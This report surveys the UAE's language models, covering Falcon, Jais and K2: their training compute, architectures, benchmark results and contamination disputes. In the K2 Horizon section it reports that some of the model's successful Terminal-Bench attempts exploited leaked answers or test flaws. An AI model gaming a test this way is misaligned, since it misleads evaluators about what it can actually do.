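The two rankings came from different tests. In 2023 the leaderboard averaged scores on four tests from a toolkit by the research group EleutherAI, according to a TII press release in Eye of Riyadh. They covered school science, common sense, exam knowledge and resistance to popular falsehoods. Within a year the best open models were close to human scores on several of them, so the tests no longer separated good models from very good ones. In June 2024 Hugging Face switched to six harder tests, including graduate-level science, competition mathematics and following precise instructions. It retired the leaderboard in March 2025, saying that even these tests were losing relevance. Bloomberg was citing a list that Hugging Face had already stopped updating.

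The field had also grown from a few dozen models to thousands. Many were copies of Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama that hobbyists had slightly retrained or merged, so one strong model could fill dozens of places. The list also mixed models of all sizes. TII's newest general models at the time had at most 10 billion parameters, and the institute said at their release that the largest led every model with fewer than 13 billion. A rank outside the top 500 probably means that about a dozen developers were ahead of TII.

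But Falcon had fallen behind even on MMLU, a set of exam questions that stayed the same. Falcon-180B scored 70.6%. In April 2024 Meta reported 79.5% for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, well under half of Falcon's size. That December, the Chinese company DeepSeek reached about 87% with DeepSeek-V3.

Falcon also fell behind in downloads. By early 2024, TII had counted more than 43 million for the first version of Falcon, while Meta claimed 170 million for its latest Llama, according to OODA Loop's *UAE releases new Falcon AI model to challenge Meta OpenAI*. About a year later, TII put the total for all Falcon models at 55 million, while Meta claimed a billion for Llama and Alibaba more than 300 million for Qwen. Llama's total had gone from about four times Falcon's to about eighteen times. The developers reported these totals themselves, and automated systems that repeatedly download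 the same files inflate all of them. DeepSeek is harder to compare because many people use it through its own app, but its R1 model alone had about 11 million downloads from Hugging Face by September 2025.

### Why TII lost ground

Falcon may have fallen behind partly because TII trained it with too little compute. The table estimates each model's training compute with the usual rule of thumb. For DeepSeek-V3, it counts only the parameters used for each token.

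| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 11 billion | about 5 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Falcon 3 7B | December 2024 | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion per token) | about 15 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
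| Falcon-H1-34B | May 2025 | 34 billion | about 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

Meta used ten times as much compute on one model within a year of Falcon-180B, which explains much of the gap between them. But DeepSeek also pulled ahead, using slightly less compute than TII had used in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so the model can be much larger for the same amount of arithmetic. DeepSeek also had 15 more months of other people's published research to draw on. TII could have afforded a training run of that size, since it had already done one.

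The loss of staff is another possible explanation. The three people who had run the training of Falcon-180B left within weeks of its release, and TII published no new model for eight months. The next one, Falcon 2, was a sixteenth of the size. The timing fits, but some of the original team stayed. Hamza Alobeidli, a lead author of the 2023 Falcon paper, was still working on TII's Arabic models in 2026. The later technical reports also show a capable group that ran many careful experiments. The departures probably explain the delay better than they explain what TII chose to build afterwards.

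TII's leaders say they chose to build small models. Faisal Al Bannai, secretary general of TII's parent council, said in 2025 that AI leadership "is not about scale for the sake of scale", Aletihad reported. TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* describes efficiency as a deliberate priority for a model released in January 2026. These statements came after Falcon had fallen behind, and in 2023 TII had advertised using four times Meta's compute. Still, the statements are consistent with its releases, since from 2024 on TII built models that run on one or two chips, and no later Falcon clearly used more compute than the 180-billion-parameter model.

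Fast competition probably made that choice attractive. Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released strong open models between December 2023 and December 2024, and any one of them would have overtaken a second Falcon-180B within months. EnterpriseAM, summarising another Bloomberg report, adds that G42 was prioritising its data centres and its investments in companies such as OpenAI over its own models, and that some Emirati firms were building products on existing models. G42 and TII are separate organisations, but both answer to Abu Dhabi, which had the money for larger training runs and spent it elsewhere.

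### Falcon 2, Falcon Mamba and Falcon 3

TII released Falcon 2 in May 2024 with 11 billion parameters, along with a version that could also read images. It said the model matched Google's and Meta's models of similar size. Falcon 2 was otherwise conventional, and few people outside the UAE adopted it.

Falcon Mamba, a seven-billion-parameter model released that August, was a more original experiment because it did not use attention. TII replaced attention with Mamba, a type of state-space model (SSM) that two American researchers had published in late 2023. Attention keeps a record of every earlier token and looks back through all of them. An SSM reads the text in order and updates a fixed amount of memory at each token, so its memory does not grow with the length of the text. But because the model must compress everything it has read into that fixed space, it is worse at recalling an exact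 phrase or number from far back.

With Falcon 3, in December 2024, TII tried to produce a whole family of models with less computing. The models range from one to ten billion parameters, but TII did only one large training run, for the seven-billion-parameter model, on 1,024 H100 chips. It made the ten-billion-parameter model by duplicating some of that model's layers and training the result on two trillion more tokens. It made the two smallest models by cutting parts out of a larger one and training what remained to imitate the original, which took fewer than 100 billion tokens.

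### How Falcon-H1 combines two kinds of memory

Falcon-H1, which TII released in May 2025, is a hybrid model that combines attention with a state-space model (SSM) so that each offsets the other's weakness. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov et al., 2025) describes six models with 0.5 to 34 billion parameters, including two designs at 1.5 billion. They cover 18 languages, including Arabic. TII released them under a more permissive licence than Falcon-180B's.

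The SSM in Falcon-H1 is Mamba-2. It splits the stream of numbers that represents the text into several thousand channels. Each channel has its own memory, a list of 256 numbers in all but the smallest model. Two equations describe what happens when token t arrives:

h(t+1) = A(t) × h(t) + B(t) × d(t) × x(t)

y(t) = C(t) × h(t) + D × x(t)

Here x is the incoming number, h the memory and y the output. A is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory the channel keeps. B sets where in the memory the new information goes, and d sets how strongly the channel writes it. C determines what the channel reads out, and D passes part of the input straight to the output. The model calculates A, B, C and d from the text, so it can learn to write a person's name strongly into memory and almost ignore a filler word.

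In these equations, an early token's influence is multiplied by A at every later step, so an SSM gradually loses information about it. If A were 0.99 throughout, less than 1% of that influence would remain after 500 tokens. Attention has no such decay because the original keys and values remain available.

Other hybrids, such as Jamba from the Israeli company AI21, put the two components in different layers. In Falcon-H1 every layer has both, and they work side by side on the same input. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

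mixed = input + attention(input) + SSM(input)

output = mixed + feed-forward(mixed)

TII also describes the two outputs as being joined end to end before a final projection. This is equivalent, because multiplying the joined list by one large matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part by its own matrix and adding the products.

The team ran small experiments on a model with about 1.2 billion parameters and 60 layers to decide how much of each component to use. They divided its inner channels into eight equal portions and tried all 21 ways of sharing these among the SSM, attention and feed-forward steps. After 70 billion tokens of training, every increase in attention above the minimum made the model clearly worse. The best mixture was two portions of SSM, one of attention and five of feed-forward, with the feed-forward step coming after the other two. Zuo and colleagues used roughly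 this ratio in all the released models. When they changed the order of the steps, the best share of SSM also changed, which they say they cannot explain.

The SSM also created a problem that attention does not have. Developers pack many short documents into one long training passage, and the SSM's memory carried over from one document into the next. The team fixed this by forcing A to almost zero at the first token of each document, which wipes the memory in one step and adds no computation.

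### Why the design saves memory

Falcon-H1's design reduces the memory needed to store keys and values. Falcon-H1-34B has 72 layers and four sets of keys and values per layer, with 128 numbers in each key and value. At two bytes per number, that comes to 2 × 72 × 4 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes per token. Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's transformer of about the same size, has 64 layers and eight sets per layer, and needs about 262 kilobytes per token. At Falcon-H1's maximum of 256K tokens, Falcon would need about 39 gigabytes and a transformer with Qwen's proportions about 69.

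The SSM's memory is tiny by comparison, and it stays the same size however much text the model has read. Falcon-H1-34B has 4,096 SSM channels per layer, so the SSM stores 4,096 × 256 × 72 numbers, or about 0.15 gigabytes at two bytes each. The keys and values of only 1,024 tokens take up as much space, so for anything longer than a few pages, attention uses nearly all the memory.

The hybrid design therefore slows the growth in memory use but doesn't stop it. The saving comes from using few sets of keys and values. A plain transformer could use just as few, but TII's experience with Falcon-7B, which has a single set, suggested that a small transformer loses accuracy that way. TII expected the SSM to make up the loss. The saving is largest in the smaller models: Falcon-H1-7B has two sets and needs less than a third of the memory per token of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. This helps people who want to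 run a model on one cheap chip or serve many users from the same machine.

### What happens without attention or the SSM

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, researchers in Valencia, tested whether the model uses both components. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), they set the output of one component to zero in every layer of the trained Falcon-H1 model with 0.5 billion parameters, then measured its accuracy on standard tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

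| | Intact model | SSM removed | Attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge), % | 56.8 | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| ARC (school science), % | 73.6 | 21.1 | 21.4 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings), % | 51.2 | 26.5 | 36.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % | 40.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Without the SSM, perplexity rose 53-fold, and without attention only about threefold. The model evidently relies mostly on the SSM to produce plausible text. But in both cases it scored about 25% on the four-way multiple-choice knowledge tests, no better than guessing. When the researchers removed the same number of components at random, average accuracy fell just as far. The fall in test scores therefore shows that the model cannot answer these questions with half its components removed, but it is little evidence of what each component does.

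Removing a component from a third of the layers at a time was more informative. MMLU fell to 25.5% without the SSM in the first third, but only to 53.8% without it in the last third. Removing attention from the middle third reduced the mathematics score to zero, while knowledge scores fell much less. A later study by the same group, *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), found that the SSM alone picked the same next token as the full model about two-thirds of the time, at both 0.5 billion and three billion parameters. In a small Qwen3.5 model that keeps its two components in separate layers, the equivalent figure was one-fifth.

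These results support TII's account that the model relies mainly on the SSM and uses a little attention for precision. The prompts were short, so the results do not test the main selling point of an SSM, its advantage on long texts. A model that loses a component after training also differs from one trained without it, and a larger model might balance the two components differently.

The first Valencia study also independently compared Falcon-H1 with a newer rival, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is almost 50% larger. The intact Falcon-H1 model scored 56.8% on MMLU, against 48.9% for Qwen. The two were within a point of each other on ARC and HellaSwag, and Falcon did worse on a test of common misconceptions. The study used subsets of the questions and was not intended as a ranking, but the result makes TII's claims for its smallest models more believable.

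Zuo and colleagues report that in TII's own tests, the largest Falcon-H1 model, with 34 billion parameters, matches or beats Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. Matching the best open models of twice its size would be an achievement, but Falcon-H1 would still be far from the frontier, as DeepSeek and others were by then releasing open models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### A small model trained for mathematics

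In January 2026 TII released Falcon-H1R-7B, a version of Falcon-H1 that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-stage training in detail. Both stages ran on 256 H100 chips, which together draw about a third of a megawatt.

In the first stage, the engineers trained the model on 3.1 million examples, mostly worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and science written by another model, the "teacher". They collected up to 12 solutions to each problem, kept mainly the correct ones and gave the hardest problems more weight. A single teacher worked better than several, perhaps because their styles of reasoning conflicted.

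The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem, a program checked them, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The team also tried programming and science problems, but mathematics alone gave the best overall result. This stage raised the score on AIME 2025, an American competition for strong high-school students, from 79.6% to 83.1%, so most of the model's ability came from the teacher's solutions in the first stage.

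The comparisons below are TII's, except for the customer-service scores of GPT-OSS-20B and Apriel, which it took from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Both are open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI and Apriel from the American software company ServiceNow.

| Model (% correct) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (graduate science) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | τ²-Telecom (customer service) |
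|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 88.1 | 83.1 | 61.3 | 72.1 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.9 | 65.8 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 27.8 |
| Apriel-1.5-15B | 86.2 | 80.0 | 68.2 | 76.5 | 68.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.3 | 84.4 | 61.2 | 75.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 71.0 | 67.3 | 73.9 | 29.8 |

The mathematics results are excellent for a model of seven billion parameters. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so a gap of two or three percentage points is less than one problem, but Falcon leads Qwen3-8B by three to five problems. It also beat all seven rivals on the olympiad problems of AMO-Bench, scoring 36.3% against 26.0% for the next best. Chaabane and colleagues searched their training data for the exact wording of the test questions and found almost no matches. Such a search misses paraphrases, though, and the 2024 problems had been public for nearly two years.

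The model is weaker on tasks that depend on stored knowledge or tool use. On the customer-service test, in which a model helps a phone company's customers by operating the company's systems, it scores less than half as high as either of the two best models in the table. Small models can store fewer facts, and TII chose to train this one mainly on mathematics.

The model does better still with more computing power at the time of use. The team had it attempt each AIME 2025 problem up to 512 times, stopped attempts in which it seemed unsure, and chose the answer by a vote among the rest. It got 29 of the 30 problems right this way, using about three million tokens per problem.

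Falcon-H1R was probably among the best models of its size for mathematics when TII released it, but there is no good reason to think it still leads at the end of 2026. Most of its rivals in these tests were already five to nine months old when it came out, and small models have improved quickly since. Two months after its release, Alibaba reported just over 80% on GPQA for a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, about 20 points above Falcon-H1R. OpenAI had reported 100% on AIME 2025 for its frontier model GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

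### From Falcon Arabic to Falcon-Emirati

TII returned to Arabic in May 2025 with Falcon Arabic, a seven-billion-parameter model built from Falcon 3. According to *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, the developers added 32,000 Arabic tokens to the vocabulary and trained the model on text by Arabic speakers rather than translations. A model with few Arabic tokens splits words into many fragments, which slows its Arabic answers and leaves less room for long documents.

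TII released a stronger family in January 2026. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) describes models with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens split almost equally among Arabic, English and other languages. The team filtered the Arabic text with tools that analyse spelling, word forms and sentence structure, and added much more text in Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and North African dialects. TII appears to have started from the finished Falcon-H1 models, since it wanted to preserve their abilities and 300 billion tokens is far too few to train a 34-billion-parameter model from scratch. If so, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used for Falcon-H1-34B.

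The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard ranks language models on Arabic, roughly as Hugging Face's main ranking did on English. It averages scores on tests that include school exams, Arabic grammar and questions about safe behaviour. TII helped Hugging Face and a community of Arabic developers set it up in 2024. The 34-billion-parameter Falcon scored 75.36% on its tests, according to *UAE-Built Falcon-H1 Arabic Leads LLM Benchmarks*, an article in TechMGZN magazine. TII ran the tests itself, using different software from the leaderboard's, and expects the difference to change scores by less than a point.

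| TII's own results (%) | 3 billion | 7 billion | 34 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard | about 62 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| Science and mathematics, native Arabic questions (3LM) | about 82 | about 92 | about 96 |
| Arab culture (ArabCulture) | about 62 | almost 80 | almost 80 |
| Dialects (AraDiCE) | about 50 | about 55 | about 53 |

Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family* reports that the largest model beat Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, again in TII's evaluation. Both rivals were more than a year old. Going from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the science score, but the dialect score stayed a little above 50%. The most likely reason is a lack of dialect text in the training data, which a bigger model cannot make up for.

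In October 2026 TII went further in this direction with Falcon-Emirati, a seven-billion-parameter model for the vocabulary, idioms and culture of the Emirati dialect, according to Aletihad. It was one of three models TII announced together, Al Bayan reported. In *Falcon-Emirati*, the institute's own account, Alsuwaidi (2026) writes that the model is meant to learn "the dialect, the culture, and the nuance". TII had published Alyah, a test of Emirati dialect for language models, in January 2026. A model should do well on a test its own developers wrote, because the same people decided which words and customs matter. Ratings from Emiratis who had no connection to TII and did not know which model had written which answer would be better evidence of how well the model knows the dialect.

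The same week, *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented a model that turns speech into text. Speech is a sensible target because people use dialect mostly when they talk. But TII had a foreign competitor here too. In July the Canadian company Cohere had released an open Arabic speech model that covers all the major dialects, and called it the most accurate open one available (Cohere, 2026).

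### Whether Arabic needs its own models

TII's *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size* cites research showing that Arabic lacks large sets of carefully labelled text, above all for dialects and informal speech. Small changes in an Arabic word change its function, word order is flexible, and people switch between dialect and the formal written language in the same conversation. A system trained mainly on English can produce a grammatical reply that misses the point. Hakim Hacid, who leads TII's AI work, argues in TII's *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard* that better data and wider dialect coverage let a small model beat larger ones on Arabic tests.

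The objection to building Arabic models is that the large general models have learned Arabic anyway. ArabicMMLU, a 2024 test from MBZUAI, the AI university in Abu Dhabi, uses questions from school exams across the Arab world. GPT-4 scored 72.5% on it, and the best Arabic-centred model scored 62.3%. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its strongest models scored about 90% on MMLU questions professionally translated into Arabic, a few points below their English scores. Much of what a model needs to answer an exam question is the same in every language. TII relies on this too, since about two-thirds of the training text for Falcon-H1 Arabic was not Arabic.

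These tests mostly use formal Arabic, though, and a model can pass them without understanding a phone call in Emirati dialect. The dialect scores of about 50% suggest that understanding dialect was still an unsolved problem in 2026, including for TII. General models may also be weak at it, but the exam results don't show whether they are. The case for specialised work is therefore good for dialect, speech and local culture, but poor for knowledge and reasoning. It is mainly a case for specialised data, since Cohere built its speech model by giving a general one extra training on Arabic, and any developer with good Emirati recordings could do the same with the strongest open model available.

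The other reason for a state to build its own model is control. Michael Bronstein, an AI professor at Oxford, told Bloomberg that such models let governments depend less on foreign technology and have more say over their AI systems, according to EnterpriseAM. A ministry that sends citizens' letters to a closed American model depends on the company's terms and prices, and on the US government. It can avoid this by downloading Qwen or Llama, which it can run on machines in Abu Dhabi indefinitely without anyone's permission, but it can't check which texts and opinions the foreign developer trained into the model. TII can check this for Falcon, and it can correct the model when it gets an Emirati custom or a point of law wrong. This is still less independence than the term "sovereign AI" implies, because TII trains its models on American chips.

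## Jais and K2: the models of G42 and the AI university, 2023–2026

While TII was training Falcon on mostly English text, G42 and MBZUAI started a second line of models focused on Arabic. They released the first, Jais, in August 2023 and named it after the country's highest mountain. MBZUAI later moved on to general-purpose models called K2, which are unrelated to the Kimi K2 and K3 models of the Chinese company Moonshot. By the autumn of 2026 the K2 models were the strongest in the UAE, and G42 was doing more with other companies' models than with its own.

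### How English made up for scarce Arabic

Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Jais and Jais-chat* that the main obstacle was a shortage of Arabic text. The team, from MBZUAI, Cerebras and the G42 company Inception, gathered 55 billion tokens of Arabic from web pages, news, books and Wikipedia, and machine-translated another 18 billion from English. English collections of the time reached two trillion tokens. By DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the Arabic text was enough to train a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters, although the team put the limit at 6 or 7 billion.

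The team made up the difference with English. They trained test models with 590 million to 30 billion parameters on a fixed amount of Arabic and varying amounts of English, then measured how well each model predicted Arabic text it had not seen. Adding English worsened the predictions of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, probably because the two languages competed for limited capacity, but improved those of models with 6.7 billion or more. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on two English tokens for every Arabic one clearly beat a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Arabic alone. A large enough model can apparently learn facts and reasoning in English and use them in Arabic.

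The 30-billion-parameter model was a weak baseline, though, because it was trained on far too little text for its size, about a third of what the mixed model had. The team also tried only a few ratios at each size to save computing time, so two to one was the best of a small set at moderate scale. The team planned to try more English later, but was cautious because earlier experiments with a multilingual model had suggested that ten times as much English did harm.

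The released version of Jais had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 395 billion tokens. Of these, 232 billion were English, 116 billion were Arabic (the team used its Arabic text 1.6 times) and the rest were computer code. By the rule of thumb, training took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for Falcon-180B. The team also built a vocabulary that gave Arabic and English equal weight. It needs barely more than one token for the average Arabic word, compared with more than four for GPT-2's vocabulary.

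Sahu and colleagues reported that Jais beat every other open model in Arabic by a sizeable margin. Closed models stayed ahead. On ArabicMMLU, the best Arabic-centred model was a later version of Jais with 30 billion parameters, which scored about ten points below GPT-4.

### What Jais 2 changed

*Jais 2* (2026), a report by the same three organisations, describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team had 624 billion Arabic tokens, almost nine times as many as for the first Jais. The old software had rejected pages with even a little noise, while the new version kept most of them and cleaned them sentence by sentence. The team also added 26 billion tokens of selected poetry, literature, religious texts and science.

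Having more Arabic text changed the best training mixture. In trials with a fixed amount of text, one Arabic token to two English ones still worked well. But the team wanted to use all its Arabic, and when it did, a ratio of 1:1.5 worked better than 1:1. The final mixture was 28% Arabic, 40% general web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic text. That implies about 2.2 trillion tokens in total, and about 9 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model, a quarter of Falcon-180B's compute.

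For the last tenth of training, the team switched to a data mixture with more mathematics and code, and it credits this change with raising average scores by 5–9%. The changes were much smaller in its published trial on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, where Arabic accuracy rose from 42.5% to 42.7% and the mathematics score fell from 3.4% to 2.4%. The larger Arabic collection is a more likely source of the improvement over the first Jais.

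The finished models outscored the other open models they were compared with on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard's tests and on AraGen, a test of written answers in Arabic. The team also gave them special training in poetry, cooking, religious questions and dream interpretation. Dialects were still thinly covered, as the 17 included made up about 600 million tokens, or 0.1% of the Arabic training text.

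### Cerebras and the Condor Galaxy computers

The Jais team trained its models on machines from Cerebras, a Californian company that makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which chip makers normally cut into dozens of chips. One processor is about the size of a dinner plate. A separate unit stores the model's parameters and sends them to every machine one layer at a time. Each machine works on different text, and the network adds up their corrections on the way back. Engineers therefore don't have to split the model among chips, which was the hardest part of training Falcon on Amazon's servers. The Jais 2 team measured training as nearly 64 times faster on 64 machines than on one.

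Cerebras built a series of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy in partnership with G42. The first two, with 64 machines each, are in California, and a third is in Texas. The first Jais used 16 machines and Jais 2 up to 64. Abu Dhabi had paid for the machines, but they were in the United States, where they needed no export licence, so Jais is no better evidence than Falcon of computing power inside the UAE.

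Emirati money kept Cerebras, an American rival of Nvidia, in business. When the company first filed for a stock-market listing, in 2024, it disclosed that G42 had provided 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024. Its 2026 filing showed that G42's share had fallen to 24% in 2025, but MBZUAI provided another 62%. Together they still accounted for 86% of the company's $510 million revenue, or about $440 million. Cerebras later signed large contracts with OpenAI.

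The university's share, more than $300 million, is very large for a graduate school. K2 Horizon, its main project of 2026, doesn't account for the spending, because the institute trained those models on Nvidia chips. The university probably bought much of the Cerebras equipment to run models rather than train them. Cerebras machines run models very fast, and the larger Jais 2 model generates up to 2,000 tokens per second on them.

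### K2 Think and its mathematics scores

In September 2025 MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, the UAE's first well-known reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) claimed in *K2-Think* that it matched or surpassed much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1, and that it had the best mathematics scores of any open model. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning.

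Its reported mathematics score of 68% was an average over 263 problems from four tests. Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich who run MathArena, which compares models on competition problems, objected to the score. They found that about half of the 173 problems in the largest test, Omni-MATH-Hard, had also been in the model's training data. Because that test supplied two-thirds of the problems, the overlap could have raised the average considerably.

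The ETH researchers also found the comparison unequal. K2 Think worked with a plan written by another model, and the system chose the best of three answers, while its rivals answered once without help. The K2 team had run GPT-OSS at a medium reasoning setting instead of its highest. In ETH's own tests, K2 Think performed respectably for its size but fell well short of the large models it was supposed to match.

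The later K2 reports avoid most of these problems. The K2 Horizon team used Artificial Analysis's evaluation set-up for nine of its tests, ran most rival models at their highest settings, and described how it removed test questions from its training text.

### From K2 to K2 Horizon

MBZUAI was training models from scratch at the same time. Its LLM360 project had released the first K2, with 65 billion parameters, in 2024. In May 2025 the university set up the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The institute's next base model, K2-V2, had 70 billion parameters. K2 Think V2, released in early 2026, was built on it instead of Qwen. Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* describes the new version as the first K2 Think that was open from end to end, and as a milestone for the UAE's technological sovereignty.

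K2 Horizon followed on 3 September 2026, with six models for devices ranging from watches to servers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 team's technical report, gives enough detail to estimate the training compute of each model. The token counts below cover the main training and a later stage that taught the models to handle long documents.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Training text (tokens) | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
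|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3 × 10²² |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion | 24 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| 7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 24 trillion | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 24 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 36B-A4B | 36 billion | 4.7 billion | 24 trillion | 7 × 10²³ |
| 375B-A23B | 376 billion | 24 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

The flagship took less compute than Falcon-180B had three years earlier, because it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only a sixteenth of its parameters for each token. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter model took the most compute. Training all six took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two and a half times as much as Falcon-180B. At realistic speeds on the Nvidia H200 chips the institute used, that would take about 6 million chip-hours, or roughly $20 million at $3 an hour. The estimate leaves out salaries,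 failed runs and the cost of producing 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training text.

The flagship's training error sometimes jumped, and the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model 40 times during the main training. Near step 199,555 the error rose from about 0.9 to about 18, and restarting from the nearest copy led to the same jump. The run got past that point only when the engineers went back more than 3,000 steps, and more jumps followed soon after.

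The 36-billion-parameter model has the most original design. Other mixture-of-experts models choose among alternative versions of the feed-forward step. This one also chooses among alternative ways of computing the values that attention reads, using four of 64 for each token. With about a seventh of the active parameters, it came within a few points of the 32-billion-parameter model on every test. Both were trained on the same text, but the 36-billion-parameter model also used the standard mixture-of-experts method, so the comparison can't show how much choosing among value computations contributed.

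After the main training, the team used reinforcement learning to make five specialist copies of the flagship, for search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions. It merged them into one model, then trained that model on examples of completed tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the pass rate rose from 37.8% to 46.1% after the merge and to 70.2% after training on the examples. The team had generated most of these examples with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, both Chinese models. The institute had its own base model by then, but it still depended on Chinese models for much of the flagship's skill at practical work.

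### How far K2 Horizon is from the best models

The table shows part of the K2 team's comparison of the flagship with four open-weight models and three closed ones. GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 are Chinese open-weight models, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are closed American ones.

| Test (%) | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 67.5 | 71.6 |
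| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 20.6 | 16.9 |

K2 Horizon is strong at practical tasks and weaker at expert science. The team used a second model to check K2 Horizon's Terminal-Bench result for cheating. It flagged 24 of 500 successful attempts as exploiting leaked answers or flaws in the test, and excluding these lowers the score to 66.9%.

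The team claims first or second place among open-weight models on most practical and coding tests, but that depends on the choice of rivals. The comparison left out Kimi K3, which had come out in July and which the team had used to write training examples. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' average of nine tests, Kimi K3 scored 57 and GLM-5.2 scored 51. K2 Horizon scored 47 at its release, up from 17 for its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The best closed models, from Anthropic, were above 62. By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* listed K2 Horizon at 31, against a median of 18 for large open-weight models. Artificial Analysis had apparently changed the tests in its index, so 31 and 47 are not comparable.

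The K2 team's own test of mathematical proofreading shows a wider gap. It asked 11 models to find errors in 200 research preprints, most of which their authors had later corrected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the errors, the leading Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 found 51.5% and 48.8%, and the K2 flagship, K2 Horizon, found 35.7%. The test did not penalize wrong reports, which helped Astra because it reported about 15 possible errors per paper, while the others reported 2 to 7. K2 Horizon is also much smaller than Kimi K3, which uses more than four times as many parameters per token.

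Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models in 2026 were on average about four months behind the best closed ones. K2 Horizon was behind the best open-weight models, so it was further behind the best closed ones.

The smaller K2 models did better against rivals of their size. The seven-billion-parameter model solved 72.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, against 50.8% for Alibaba's nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. But Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 beat the 32-billion-parameter K2 model on seven of nine measures, often by a wide margin. MBZUAI (2026) nonetheless called that K2 model one of the most capable that people can run on their own machines.

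### What publishing everything gives, and what it costs

MBZUAI calls K2 Horizon the largest fully open release in history, but it was incomplete at launch. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* the next day that the promised training data was missing, and the model's download page, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, listed the data, training code and intermediate versions as still to come. By November the institute had published 21.6 terabytes of data, 380 saved versions of the models and the records of 58 training runs. For the later stages, it published the programs that generate the data instead of the data.

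Openness gives a small country credibility that it would otherwise struggle to earn. Few outsiders will take an Emirati press release on trust, but they can check a model whose training text is public. Such checks can also be damaging, as they were for K2 Think. Critics could find the overlap only because the training data was available, and the data also helped them show where the scores had gone wrong.

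The K2 team trained two pairs of models on identical batches of text, so anyone can study how size or design changes what a model learns. The leading laboratories don't offer outside researchers this. If many researchers build on K2, the university gains citations, recruits and some influence over common methods. Emirati officials can also inspect K2's training text, as TII can inspect Falcon's.

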